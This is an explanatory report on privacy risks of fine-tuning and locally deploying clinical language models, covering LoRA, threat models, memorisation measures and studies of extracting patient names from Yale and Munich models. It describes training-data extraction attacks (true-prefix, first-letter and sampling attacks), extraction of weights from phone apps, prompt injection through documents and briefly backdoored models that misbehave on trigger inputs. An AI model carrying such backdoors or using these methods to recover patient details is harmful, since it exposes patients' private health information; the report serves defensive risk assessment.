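# Privacy and security risks of running fine-tuned language models locally on patient data

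## Local clinical language models and the people who might attack them

A local clinical language model is an AI system for reading and writing text that a hospital, clinic or individual clinician runs on hardware they control, such as a server, laptop or even a phone. Clinicians use these models to summarise records, draft notes and get suggestions about a diagnosis. The usual alternative is to send patient information to a company that runs the model on its own computers, and privacy is the main reason to run the model locally instead. Some clinics and research groups also train the model on patient records or on conversations between doctors and patients. This training can make the answers more clinically useful, but the model file may then contain private text that was previously stored only in the records database.

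Local deployment is meant to prevent incidents like a recent one at Monument Health, which operates in South Dakota and Wyoming. It blocked OpenEvidence, an outside AI tool that answers clinical questions, after discovering that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). A ban alone is unlikely to solve the problem because demand for such tools is large. The same article cites a count of 271 million queries to OpenEvidence from 952,008 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026.

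A model inside the hospital gives those clinicians a substitute that keeps patient data on site, and the loss in quality may be small. ICT&health's *On-premise medical AI nears cloud model performance* describes a September 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* that tested several models on 551 patient cases. The best local model, Qwen-3.5, reached the right diagnosis in about 90.0% of cases, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.2, a cloud model that OpenAI has since superseded. The tests were retrospective simulations covering seven conditions, and the gap may be wider on other tasks.

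### How a clinic makes and runs one

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model, which are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. Clinics rarely train a model from scratch. They download a general-purpose base model, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, and adapt it.

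Fine-tuning adapts a model by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of texts. The training program gives the model a record, compares its prediction for each token with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Training seeks weights that maximise the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), where x is the input, yₜ is the token at position t and y₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before it. The loss is the negative average of these log probabilities, so a low loss means that the model assigns high probability to the tokens in a text. Learning a patient's surname can lower the loss just as learning a general clinical pattern can, so the model can memorise patient text.

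Full fine-tuning changes every weight and yields a new file as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much cheaper method, now very common. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. Take one such matrix W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number. The adapted matrix is

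W' = W + BA

This formula omits a constant that scales BA. B and A together form the adapter. B starts at zero, so the clinical model is identical to the base model before training, and any later difference comes from fitting the clinic's texts.

The adapters for a small language model can fit on a memory stick. Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model, has 3.8 billion weights. Its predecessor, Phi-3-mini, has the same number, and the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes it as small enough for a phone. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) reports that Phi-3-mini has about 32 layers, each 3,072 numbers wide. Assume that Phi-3.5-mini has the same dimensions and that a clinic attaches adapters of rank 16 to four square matrices in every layer. Each matrix holds 3,072 × 3,072 weights, about 9.4 million, and its adapter holds 16 × (3,072 + 3,072) = 98,304. Four adapters per layer over 32 layers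 come to 12,582,912 numbers, about a third of one per cent of the model's size. At 16 bits per number, they take up about 25 megabytes. For the far larger GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

After training, the clinic can keep the adapter as a separate file or add BA into W and store only the sum, W'. *Bespoke Large Language Models for Digital Triage Assistance in Mental Health Care* (2024) describes this merging step for a psychiatric triage model. The merged model runs as fast as the base model and retains everything the adapter learned, since W' includes BA.

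Clinics then quantise the model to save memory, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 3.8 billion weights takes up 7.6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1.9 gigabytes at 4 bits, which a phone can hold. Quantisation rounds each weight regardless of what it helps to encode, so it is no substitute for removing patient text before training.

A serving program such as Ollama or llama.cpp loads the finished file, accepts requests and returns the model's text. On a hospital server, other software usually runs on top of it. A common addition is record search (retrieval-augmented generation), which finds relevant passages in the patient's record and gives them to the model along with the question. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes such a system at a European university hospital, where a local copy of Qwen3-235B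 draws on patient data from inside the record software. After a pilot with 28 physicians, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it in five months. A model that can also choose and use tools over several steps, such as searching a record and then sending a message, is called an agent.

Patient information can reach a model through record search or fine-tuning. Record search adds the information to the conversation for a single answer, and the hospital can still apply its ordinary access rules to the search. Fine-tuning uses the information to adjust the model's weights, where access rules can't separate one patient's information from another's.

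### What stays at risk when no data leaves

A hospital that runs a language model locally does not send patient data to a provider or have the provider store it. This removes the risks that someone intercepts the data in transit, that a breach at the provider exposes it, or that the provider's staff look at it out of curiosity. The hospital no longer has to rely on a contract to protect against these risks.

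Many risks remain, however, when a model runs locally. *SoK* (Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of privacy in healthcare language models, sorts attackers into insiders and outsiders, and most of the people it lists do not need a cloud provider to expose patient data. Nurses and doctors export records through informal channels. Engineers who prepare training data leave names in debugging logs and intermediate tables because it is convenient. Administrators misconfigure shared drives. Ransomware gangs attack the hospital's own servers, as happened to the British health service with WannaCry. Fine-tuning adds to this exposure because someone must first collect the records in one place.

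Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* that patient data leaks less through a model's internals than through the way a hospital connects the model to other systems. This is the reviewers' judgement, not a measurement. It seems right for a model that stays on a well-guarded server, but it is much less convincing if the model file leaves the server, because anyone who receives the file can study the internals for as long as they like.

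A threat model describes what needs protecting, from whom, and what each attacker can access. For a local clinical model, this means protecting the records used in training, ongoing conversations, the weights, and the correctness of the output. Attackers differ mainly in their access. An attacker with black-box access can only query the model and read its answers, while one with white-box access has the weights.

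| Possible attacker | Access | What is most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Staff member with a login | Black-box: questions and answers, sometimes the probabilities behind them | Training records; other patients' files, if the record search ignores permissions |
| Thief with the file, from a stolen laptop, phone or backup | White-box: unlimited use of a private copy | Training records, weights, any conversations saved on the device |
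| Partner given the weights, such as another hospital or the users of an app | White-box, with permission | Training records |
| Supplier of the base model or of a ready-made adapter | Shaped the weights before the clinic's training; may later query the finished model or obtain a copy | Correct output; training records, if the supplier regains access |
| Author of a document the model reads, such as a referral letter | No login and no file, but control over part of the text in a conversation | Current conversations, records within an agent's reach, correct output |
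| Administrator of the serving machine, or an intruder on it | Files, memory and logs | All four |

A partner who has received the file can do whatever a thief can, but is easy to overlook because nobody has broken in or stolen anything. A supplier does the damage before the clinic is involved. Aroua and colleagues describe attackers who upload models to public repositories such as Hugging Face. These models do well on standard tests and misbehave only on particular inputs, such as certain medical codes or symptom phrases. Malicious adapters can do the same. Someone who writes a document can attack through prompt injection, which means putting text in a letter or note that the model follows as though it were an instruction.

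Having a copy of the model's weights gives an attacker a large practical advantage over being able only to send it queries. A hospital can log a staff member's queries, limit their number and close the account, but it can do none of this once the weights are on somebody else's computer. The holder of the weights can also compute things that the model's answers alone don't reveal, such as its exact loss on a chosen text. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 studies, reports one comparison from mobile apps in which researchers tried to trick models into wrong outputs. They succeeded 89.03% of the time with the weights in a usable form and 10.23% of the time with queries alone. The experiment measured errors, not leaked records, so it supports the general point about access but doesn't show how often an attack would expose patient data.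 The review's table of attack results has only two entries on data privacy, one on activity data from wearable devices and the other on images, and neither tests a language model trained on clinical text.

### A psychiatric app that carries its own weights

*Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) presents a phone app that takes local deployment about as far as it can go, with no patient data leaving the device ("zero-egress"). The work is motivated by a serious concern that soldiers, prisoners and refugees may avoid psychiatric care altogether if they think a commander, a court or an institution could see what they say. The app works in airplane mode, which addresses part of that fear.

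The team fine-tuned three small models (Gemma, Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2) to read a conversation between psychiatrist and patient and return a diagnosis. They used adapters of rank 16 on the same four matrices per layer as in the count above, merged them into the base models and quantised the result to 4 bits. The app ships with the resulting files, which include a smaller and a larger version of Gemma and take up about 4.9 gigabytes. When a clinician enters a conversation, each model proposes a diagnosis with a confidence score. Another program on the phone then combines the proposals by weighted vote and checks the winner against a list of diagnostic criteria.

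The app's protections for conversations in progress are sensible. It opens no network connection while the models run. It keeps the conversation in temporary memory unless the user chooses to save it, and it encrypts saved sessions with a key that never leaves the phone. It sends no usage statistics. Bandara and colleagues say this design addresses access by cloud providers, interception in transit, re-identification from usage logs, and unauthorised model updates. They exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the phone, which they leave to its operating system.

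The paper calls its zero-egress constraint "not a configurable option", but the app offers three modes, and only Private AI keeps data on the phone. Cloud AI sends it to a server, and the third mode connects to OpenAI through the clinician's own account. The paper recommends Private AI for all psychiatric work, and a label under each answer shows which mode produced it, but the protection still depends on a busy clinician choosing the slower setting. In one demonstration session, the first visible words took 7.5 to 8 seconds to appear with the smaller Gemma model on the phone, compared with 2.5 to 3 seconds from the cloud. These times are rough readings from a screen recording, and the paper does not identify the phone.

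It is also unclear what data the models were trained on. The dataset section describes 500 publicly released simulated clinical conversations, about 333 of which were used for training, but an earlier passage in the same paper refers to approximately 2,000 annotated records. That number may have been carried over from the team's previous system, which *Standardization of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2025) describes as trained on about 2,000 records "compiled from multiple data sources". The discrepancy matters for privacy. If the app's models were trained only on the 500 simulated conversations, their weights contain no patient data to expose. The earlier system's records may include real patients, since the 2025 paper describes them in one place as conversations that "simulate or replicate" real ones and in another as transcribed conversations between clinicians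 and patients.

### The same pipeline with real transcripts

A clinic could plausibly copy this design and train a model on its own patients' data. Bandara and colleagues plan to expand their dataset to between 5,000 and 10,000 records and to try the app with a US Army health centre, and they do not say whether the new conversations would also be simulated.

The first privacy risk would arise during training, before the app runs on a phone. The team trained its models on Google Colab, which rents out processors in Google's cloud. This was harmless because the text was public and simulated, but doing the same with real transcripts would send the whole training set to an outside provider, which the app is meant to avoid. A clinic could instead train the models on one good workstation of its own, since training used at most about 14.6 gigabytes of graphics memory and took 25 to 35 minutes per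 model.

The weights are a harder problem. The adapter is large compared with the text it learned from, so the fact that it is a tiny fraction of the model is not reassuring. The 333 training conversations ran to between 2,070 and 5,070 characters each, or at most 1.7 million characters altogether, while the adapter for Phi-3.5-mini alone has 12.6 million numbers. The training program also went over the text up to three times. Spare capacity does not, however, prove that a model has stored any particular sentence.

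Everyone who installed the app would then have a copy of those weights. Excluding physical compromise therefore leaves out the main route of attack on training records, although it is reasonable for conversations in progress, where the person holding the phone is usually the person whose secrets are on it, or their clinician. The app has a self-screening mode for patients, so a patient could install it on their own phone and receive weights trained on what other patients told their psychiatrists, without having to compromise a device.

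Bandara and colleagues keep their model's weights in encrypted storage, which helps against a casual thief but may not stop the app's own users. An app has to decrypt a model and load it into memory to use it, as *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) points out, and the phone's owner is well placed to look there. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), Sun, Sun and colleagues found in *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021) that 41% of mobile apps with machine-learning models did not protect them at all, and that models could still be extracted from 66% of those with some protection. Nayan, Guo and colleagues later extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps in *SoK* (2024), as Tsiatsikas and colleagues recount. But Nayan and colleagues also found that the more elaborate techniques, which read a model out of memory or infer it from physical traces such as timing,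 often failed on real apps although they had worked in the laboratory. These studies were about the theft of commercial property and covered many kinds of machine-learning models, so their percentages do not carry over directly to a psychiatric language model. They do suggest that a clinic should assume a determined user can get the file.

The clinic also could not take the file back. The app's weights change only when a user installs an update. If a patient withdrew consent, the clinic could retrain without that patient's transcript and publish a new version, but the old one would remain on every phone that had not been updated and in any copies made in the meantime. An attacker could harm a psychiatric clinic's patient without recovering any text from the model, because learning that someone's conversation was in the training set reveals that they were a patient there.

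A clinic that insists on real transcripts can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on its own server and letting phones send questions over the hospital's network. A stolen phone would then give a thief black-box access at most, and only until someone closed the account. But conversations would have to leave the phone, if only for the hospital's server, and the app would stop working without a connection, which rules out the field hospitals and remote clinics that Bandara and colleagues had in mind. For an app that must run offline on many people's phones, training on simulated conversations looks like the better choice. The paper's case for privacy rests almost entirely on where the models run, but the choice of training data matters more for the people whose words might be included in it.

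## How fine-tuning stores patient text in the weights

Fine-tuning rewards any correct prediction, so a model can lower its loss by storing a patient's personal details. How much it stores depends on the records and on how the clinic trains the model.

### What a training step does to a record

A psychiatric note might contain the sentence "She has not spoken to her brother Anselm since the funeral." If a base model assigns "to" a probability of 0.95 after "She has not spoken", that word adds −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to the total from which the program computes the loss. If the model assigns "Anselm" a probability of only 0.0001, the name adds 9.2, about 180 times as much.

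Each training step computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short distance the opposite way:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the weights being trained, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. With LoRA, training changes only the adapter's weights. The model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This value is 0.05 for "to" and 0.9999 for "Anselm", so the least predictable words change the weights most.

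From other records, the model can learn that a word for a relative often follows "her", but nothing in them helps it predict "Anselm". The loss on that name can fall substantially only if the weights come to link it to this particular context.

Such a link can form without overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training records while getting worse on new ones. Developers watch for overfitting by tracking the validation loss, the average loss on records held back from training. Storing a name need not affect that average, because the link to "Anselm" matters only in a context like the one above, and other patients' records rarely contain one. The model can therefore store the name and still get better at predicting everyone else's records.

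In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) trained a base model on one passage for a single step, recorded how far its loss on that passage fell, and undid the step before testing the next. They also fine-tuned models on a million passages from each of six collections and checked which passages the models reproduced word for word. In the collections of code, mathematics, web pages and books, 39% to 78% of the memorised passages had shown a larger one-step fall in loss than three-quarters of passages with a similar starting loss. In the chatbot conversations, 21% to 26% of the memorised passages had shown relatively little fall, which makes memorisation of conversations harder to predict before fine-tuning.

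Borkar and colleagues then compared memorised passages with others the model had learned equally fast. The memorised ones usually shared far more text with the rest of the training data. For chatbot passages that one model learned at a moderate speed, they counted how often each passage's eight-token strings occurred elsewhere in the data. The median count was about 5,100 for memorised passages and 105 for the rest.

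This fits how training works, because in each pass through the data the model trains a thousand times on a phrase that occurs in a thousand records, but only once on "Anselm". *Position* (2026), a paper urging researchers to study how models change during training, cites experiments in which verbatim memorisation took substantial repetition. This is somewhat reassuring for a detail that occurs once. But fine-tuning usually makes several passes over the same records, and clinical notes also repeat details, as when a therapist mentions the same brother every week for a year.

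Repetition matters much less when the model can copy the detail instead of recalling it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes in emails that a model was learning to rewrite. The code always appeared in the answer the model had to produce. When it also appeared in the input, the model learned to copy it and could not recall it later without the input, even after extensive repetition. When the code was hidden in the input, the model had to predict it from the surrounding text, and its later recall could become reliable.

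The codes were synthetic and the emails were not clinical, but the result suggests that the risk depends heavily on the task a clinic chooses. A model that reads a transcript and returns a diagnosis may never have to predict a name, provided the training program computes the loss only on the diagnosis. A model that drafts a note from a transcript can copy the name from its input. Imitating the conversation itself is the most worrying task, because the model has to predict what the patient says next, including any names.

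### Verbatim, approximate and counterfactual memorisation

Researchers measure memorisation in several ways, and the choice of measure can change the result a great deal.

Verbatim memorisation is the simplest kind to test. The tester gives the model the beginning of a training text, and if the model produces the continuation exactly, it has memorised that continuation. Most testers use greedy decoding, in which the model outputs its most probable token at every step. Borkar and colleagues used 50 tokens for the beginning and 50 for the continuation, but other studies use different lengths, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Greedy decoding also produces only one output per prompt, and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) points out that a text missing from that output may still turn up when someone samples many outputs.

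Under approximate memorisation, an output counts as memorised if it is close enough to the original. Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, count any output with a BLEU score above 0.75. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share. A threshold like this catches small changes of wording but can still miss a complete disclosure. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, gives an example from a model trained on reports of drug side effects. The original sentence ended in "maternal nimesulide use", and the model wrote "maternal use of nimesulide". The matching score, based on the longest run of shared words, fell to 54%, although both phrases disclose the same thing.

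Neither measure shows where the model got the text. A model may complete "no known drug" with "allergies" because thousands of notes contain the phrase. Counterfactual memorisation, which *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines for this purpose, compares models trained with a given record to models trained without it:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x)] − E[M(A(S′), x)]

In this formula, x is the record, A is the training procedure, and M measures how well a trained model predicts x. S stands for random subsets of the data that include x, S′ for random subsets that exclude it, and E for the average over many such subsets. A stock phrase scores near zero because both groups of models predict it about equally well.

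A record can also score high on this measure without ever appearing in an output. If training on the note raises the probability of "Anselm" from 0.0001 to 0.05, greedy decoding will probably still produce some other name, but the weights now hold information about this family. For a patient, the counterfactual measure comes closest to the question that matters, which is what the model gives away because their record was in the training data. (Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the outcome of training, addresses the same difference.)

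Measuring memorisation by comparing models trained with and without a given text requires training many models. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment with 400 models in which unconventional texts generally had the highest memorisation scores. These included passages in capitals, tables, bullet lists and text in several languages. Clinical records also contain many tables and lists, but a record of a rare disease is not necessarily an unusual text. *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, by Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues, reports a with-and-without comparison for medical image models, in which the rarest class of image was not the most memorised.

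A less demanding way to detect partial storage is to plant a secret code in the training data and measure how highly the model ranks it. Schwarzschild and colleagues ranked each planted code by probability among all 10,000 possible four-digit codes and computed its exposure, log₂ 10,000 − log₂ r, where r is the rank, so a code ranked first scores 13.3. In one run, some codes appeared only twice and others up to 64 times, and even those that appeared twice scored well above the baseline. When every planted code appeared twice, exposure fell to the baseline. A clinic that plants a few test records and finds no trace of them therefore can't be sure that its real records are equally safe.

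### Ten thousand Yale records

The most direct evidence on hospital records comes from *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected one record from each of 13,000 patients seen in the emergency departments of the Yale New Haven Health System between 2014 and 2024, and used 10,000 of these records for training. They did not de-identify the records because they wanted to see what the models would store. Each training example paired an account of the patient's illness, its date and laboratory results with a list of diagnoses.

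The team fine-tuned two models with 8 billion weights each, Llama-3-Instruct and Med-Llama-3, a version of Llama 3 with extra medical training. Fine-tuning raised the share of test cases in which Llama-3-Instruct's first proposed diagnosis was correct from 48.6% to 54.8%. To measure memorisation, the researchers gave each model the opening of a training record, let it write up to 500 tokens, and checked whether the output repeated at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original.

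| Model | 50-token input, before fine-tuning | 50-token input, after | 500-token input, before | 500-token input, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.00% | 2.29% | 7.24% | 28.17% |
| Med-Llama-3 | 0.00% | 4.63% | 8.82% | 30.52% |

The 500-token figures are high but need some discounting. The study's totals imply an average record of about 825 tokens, so anyone able to supply 500 tokens would already have most of it. The untuned models also matched up to 8.82% of records they had almost certainly never seen, probably by continuing standard wording or repeating patterns from the input. Requiring 50 identical tokens instead of 30 lowered the fine-tuned models' rates at this input length to 5.47% and 5.59%.

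Subtracting the untuned rate does not remove all the template text either. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the headings and stock sentences that Yale's doctors use, which the untuned model could not have learned. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on other Yale records, as in the counterfactual definition. A simpler check would be to run the fine-tuned model on Yale records held back from training, but the published rates cover only records it was trained on. The increase at 50 tokens, from zero to between 2% and 5%, is stronger evidence of memorisation, though some of it may be template text too.

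Matching tokens alone are not a disclosure, so Li and colleagues also looked for protected health information (PHI), the individually identifiable health information covered by the US health privacy law, HIPAA. They ran a detection tool over 10,000 outputs from the fine-tuned Llama-3-Instruct and checked each detected item against the patient's record. The model had reproduced 3,192 items: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

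These figures count items, not exposed patients, and more than two-thirds of the items are dates or ages. An age is fairly easy to guess, and it often appears in the first line of a note, so the model could have copied it from the input. The paper gives no PHI count for the untuned model, so it is unclear how many of the items the model would have produced without fine-tuning.

The 901 names are good evidence that fine-tuning can store names, but they do not show how many patients the model would identify. The study's definition of PHI goes beyond HIPAA's list of identifiers to include clinicians' names, and the paper does not separate these from patients' names. Its example is a doctor's signature at the end of an imaging report, with the real name replaced by a made-up one. A radiologist may sign hundreds of reports, and this repetition favours memorisation.

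The researchers then read 200 outputs by hand and found 128 sensitive items. Thirty were PHI that the detection tool had missed, but 23 of those were mentions of gender, which HIPAA does not list as an identifier. The other seven were dates, ages and locations. The remaining 98 items fell outside the study's definition of PHI, but may be its most worrying finding for a psychiatric clinic. They include 19 mentions of substance use or similar history, 32 of the person who gave the medical history, such as a daughter, and two of family trauma. Removing names and dates from the training data would not remove most of these details.

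Li and colleagues drew the 200 outputs from those that already overlapped noticeably with the original record, so the finding that 64% contained something sensitive does not apply to all outputs. But they made no deliberate attempt to extract secrets, and a determined attacker might get more. They also used only one record per patient, whereas a clinic that trained on years of notes would repeat each patient's details many times.

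Li and colleagues report that up to 87% of memorised content survives later fine-tuning, a figure they measured on published clinical guidelines rather than patient data. They tested Meditron-7B, a medical model whose developers had trained it on these guidelines, among other texts, and listed the guideline passages it could reproduce before and after fine-tuning on exam questions. The two lists overlapped by 87% with 500-token inputs and by 62% to 72% with shorter inputs.

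The figure suggests that a clinic should not count on later training to erase what a model has stored. This could matter if the clinic starts from a model that someone else trained on hospital notes. One such model, Me-LLaMA-13B, matched 15.32% of samples from the notes in its training data when given 50 tokens, compared with 0.10% for its Llama 2 baseline. Those notes come from MIMIC-III, a public, de-identified collection. The paper does not report how much of that text remains after further fine-tuning.

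### Memorisation over the course of training

Developers often guard against overfitting with early stopping, which means ending training when the validation loss stops improving. In the Yale study, this came too late to prevent memorisation. Li and colleagues saved a copy of Med-Llama-3 after every epoch, or full pass through the training records. The match rate had already risen substantially by epoch 3 or 4, but the validation loss kept falling until epoch 7, when diagnostic accuracy also peaked. By then the 30-token match rate was 7.53% for inputs of 100 tokens, and it reached 11.61% by epoch 10.

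Early stopping avoided the last part of the rise, which is why Li and colleagues recommend it. But the model it selected, which was the most accurate, had already memorised text. The validation loss could not have revealed this, because it measures only how well the model predicts records outside the training set.

The same pattern appears beyond one hospital. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned eight models for up to eight epochs on small public datasets. Memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before the validation loss or the task score reached its best value. Medical phrases were among the most frequently memorised, which the researchers attributed to templated and repetitive wording.

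They also found a better warning sign, which was an unusually large share of a passage's four-, five- and six-token strings in the model's output. This usually appeared before the model could reproduce the passage in full. Stopping fine-tuning when the average share across the training data passed 20% roughly halved memorisation but left task performance 7% to 9% below its best. A clinic might accept that loss more readily in a tool that sorts referrals than in one that suggests diagnoses.

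### Model size and adapter settings

Larger models memorise more of their training data. In Slack and Al Moubayed's experiments, a model with 2.8 billion weights could reproduce a 20-token continuation for 12.2% of training samples, compared with 21.8% for a 12-billion-weight model from the same family. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights reached 25.7%.

Borkar and colleagues found lower rates of memorisation with a stricter test and a single epoch of training, but larger models still memorised more. Across five sizes of Qwen-2.5, memorisation grew in proportion to N^b, where N is the number of weights and b ranged from 0.39 for chatbot conversations to 0.83 for web text. If the figure for conversations held for clinical dialogue, moving from a model with 8 billion weights to one with 3.8 billion, small enough for a phone, would cut memorisation by only about a quarter. This estimate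 is rough because it is based on five models and no clinical text, but it suggests that using a smaller model offers limited protection.

The training method can make a larger difference. Bossy and colleagues inserted real medical records from a research collection of 296 patients into sets of medical questions, repeating 30% of the records ten times. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, mostly in federated learning, where several institutions train a shared model without pooling their records. LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of 10 with little loss of accuracy. The reduction was much smaller for Mistral than for Llama 2. LoRA also helped when a single organisation did all the training, but even the lowest memorisation rate in that setting was more than ten times that of the untuned models.

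LoRA did not prevent memorisation at Yale either. Li and colleagues trained both models with rank-64 adapters, so all the match rates and PHI counts above come from LoRA models. They also used a little dropout, which randomly disables parts of the adapter during training. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports that moderate dropout reduces memorisation further with little loss of performance.

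Savine tested which adapter settings most affect memorisation, using a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and about 3,000 short passages from published medical reports. He measured how well an attacker could tell training passages from new ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Memorisation rose with the adapter's rank but levelled off at around rank 50 when he adapted all the attention matrices, the parts of the model that combine information from different tokens. A clinic that cuts the rank from 200 to 100 may therefore reduce memorisation very little.

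The choice of matrices had a clearer effect. In each layer, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, while the value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them. At rank 1, the attacker scored 0.80 when only the value matrices were adapted and 0.77 when only the output matrices were, compared with 0.68 for either the query or the key matrices. A clinic could reduce leakage by not adapting the value and output matrices, but it would probably lose some of the benefit of fine-tuning. Savine notes that the matrices that leaked most in his experiments also contributed most to performance in Hu and colleagues' original tests of LoRA.

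## Extracting patient details by querying the model

Anyone who can send text to a clinical model may be able to extract patient details from it, even without access to the model file. In an extraction attack, the attacker writes a prompt that the model is likely to complete with text from its training data, then reads the output. Success depends on what the model memorized during fine-tuning and how much the attacker already knows about the patient.

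### The true-prefix attack

The usual test is to give a model the real text that precedes a name in a training record and check whether it produces the name. Researchers call this the true-prefix attack. In the sentence "She has not spoken to her brother Anselm since the funeral", the prefix would end with "brother" and normally include some of the text before that sentence.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study from the Technical University of Munich and its hospital, count a name s as extractable if

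s = argmax f_θ(s′ | c), over all strings s′ of N tokens

Here c is the true prefix, N is the length of the name in tokens, and f_θ(s′ | c) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to the string s′ after c. The name must therefore be the model's most probable continuation of that length.

There are too many possible strings to compare them all, so testers usually approximate the most likely one with greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. This can miss the most likely string when a detail takes several tokens. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) gives the example of a date: a model may assign "12/1" a higher probability than "12/3", even though the complete date "12/31" is more probable than "12/11".

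With repeated sampling, the model instead draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different name each time. Suppose the right name has a probability of 0.02 per attempt. Greedy decoding will probably output something else, but the chance that the name appears at least once in 32 samples is

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48

A tester who holds the record can see that one of the 32 outputs is correct, but an attacker sees only a list of names, where the right one may appear once and several wrong ones more often. Sampling tests therefore show what a model could output, which may be more than an attacker could identify as correct.

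Szep and colleagues also ran an enhanced attack that adds the first letter of the name to the prefix, which rules out most wrong answers. If "Anselm" has a probability of 0.02 and all names beginning with A have a combined probability of 0.05, supplying the letter raises the probability of "Anselm" to about 0.4, which could make it the model's top choice. The real figure may differ because a lone letter can change how the text splits into tokens. An attacker might know the initial from a record that shortens names to initials.

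### Discharge summaries in Munich

Szep and colleagues tested these attacks on 26,306 German discharge summaries that the hospital's orthopaedics department wrote between 1996 and 2014. They trained models to write a follow-up plan from the rest of the summary and masked the names in the plans, so names appeared only in the input. This should be one of the safer ways to fine-tune, because the training doesn't reward a model for writing a name.

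The team fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using adapters. For most tests they supplied 50 tokens of true prefix and let the model write up to 25 more. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model, completed one name correctly under greedy decoding both before and after fine-tuning. When the team also supplied the first letter, correct completions rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, but the number of distinct names stayed at 15, so the model was completing a similarly small set of names in more places. The published counts do not separate patients from staff, and a name that recurs in many summaries could easily be a surgeon's.

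The 91 correct completions are also unusually high. Szep and colleagues trained the same model five times, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. The other four runs gave 29, 36, 36 and 36 correct completions. These are above the untuned model's 25, so fine-tuning probably had some effect, but a much smaller one than the jump to 91 suggests. No run produced more than 15 distinct names. All these counts are small compared with the number of labelled names in the collection, which is about 30,000, judging by the team's statement that 6,000 of them were 20%.

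Sampling gave mixed results. Over 32 samples per prefix, the same model's correct completions fell from 82 to 71 after fine-tuning, while distinct names rose from 37 to 46. With the first letter supplied, correct completions rose from 815 to 849, but distinct names fell from 205 to 165.

These counts only partly capture how fine-tuning changed the model's weights. The fine-tuned model gave the tokens of the real names clearly higher probabilities than the untuned model did. Some of this increase may come from memorizing particular patients, and some may come from learning where names usually appear in this hospital's summaries and which names are common there.

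Szep and colleagues also compared how often each name occurred in the training data with how often it appeared in the model's outputs. Frequency explained less than 24% of the variance. They call it a poor predictor of memorisation, which is a little strong given that 24% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49. The comparison also counted a training name wherever it appeared in the outputs, even after the wrong prefix, so it mixes recall with chance matches. Names in document headers provide better evidence. They were among the most frequent in the collection, but the model memorised them only when the team raised the learning rate about tenfold. Repetition seems to matter less when the repeated text doesn't help with the task.

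### Telling memory from guesswork

Llama 3.2 1B completed 25 names before it was fine-tuned on the hospital's records. A model can predict a common German surname from its first letter, or copy a name that already appears in the prefix. A count from the fine-tuned model alone is therefore weak evidence of what it learned from patient data, and must be compared with the untuned model's count. The counts below, with distinct names in brackets, are for greedy decoding with the first letter supplied.

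| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

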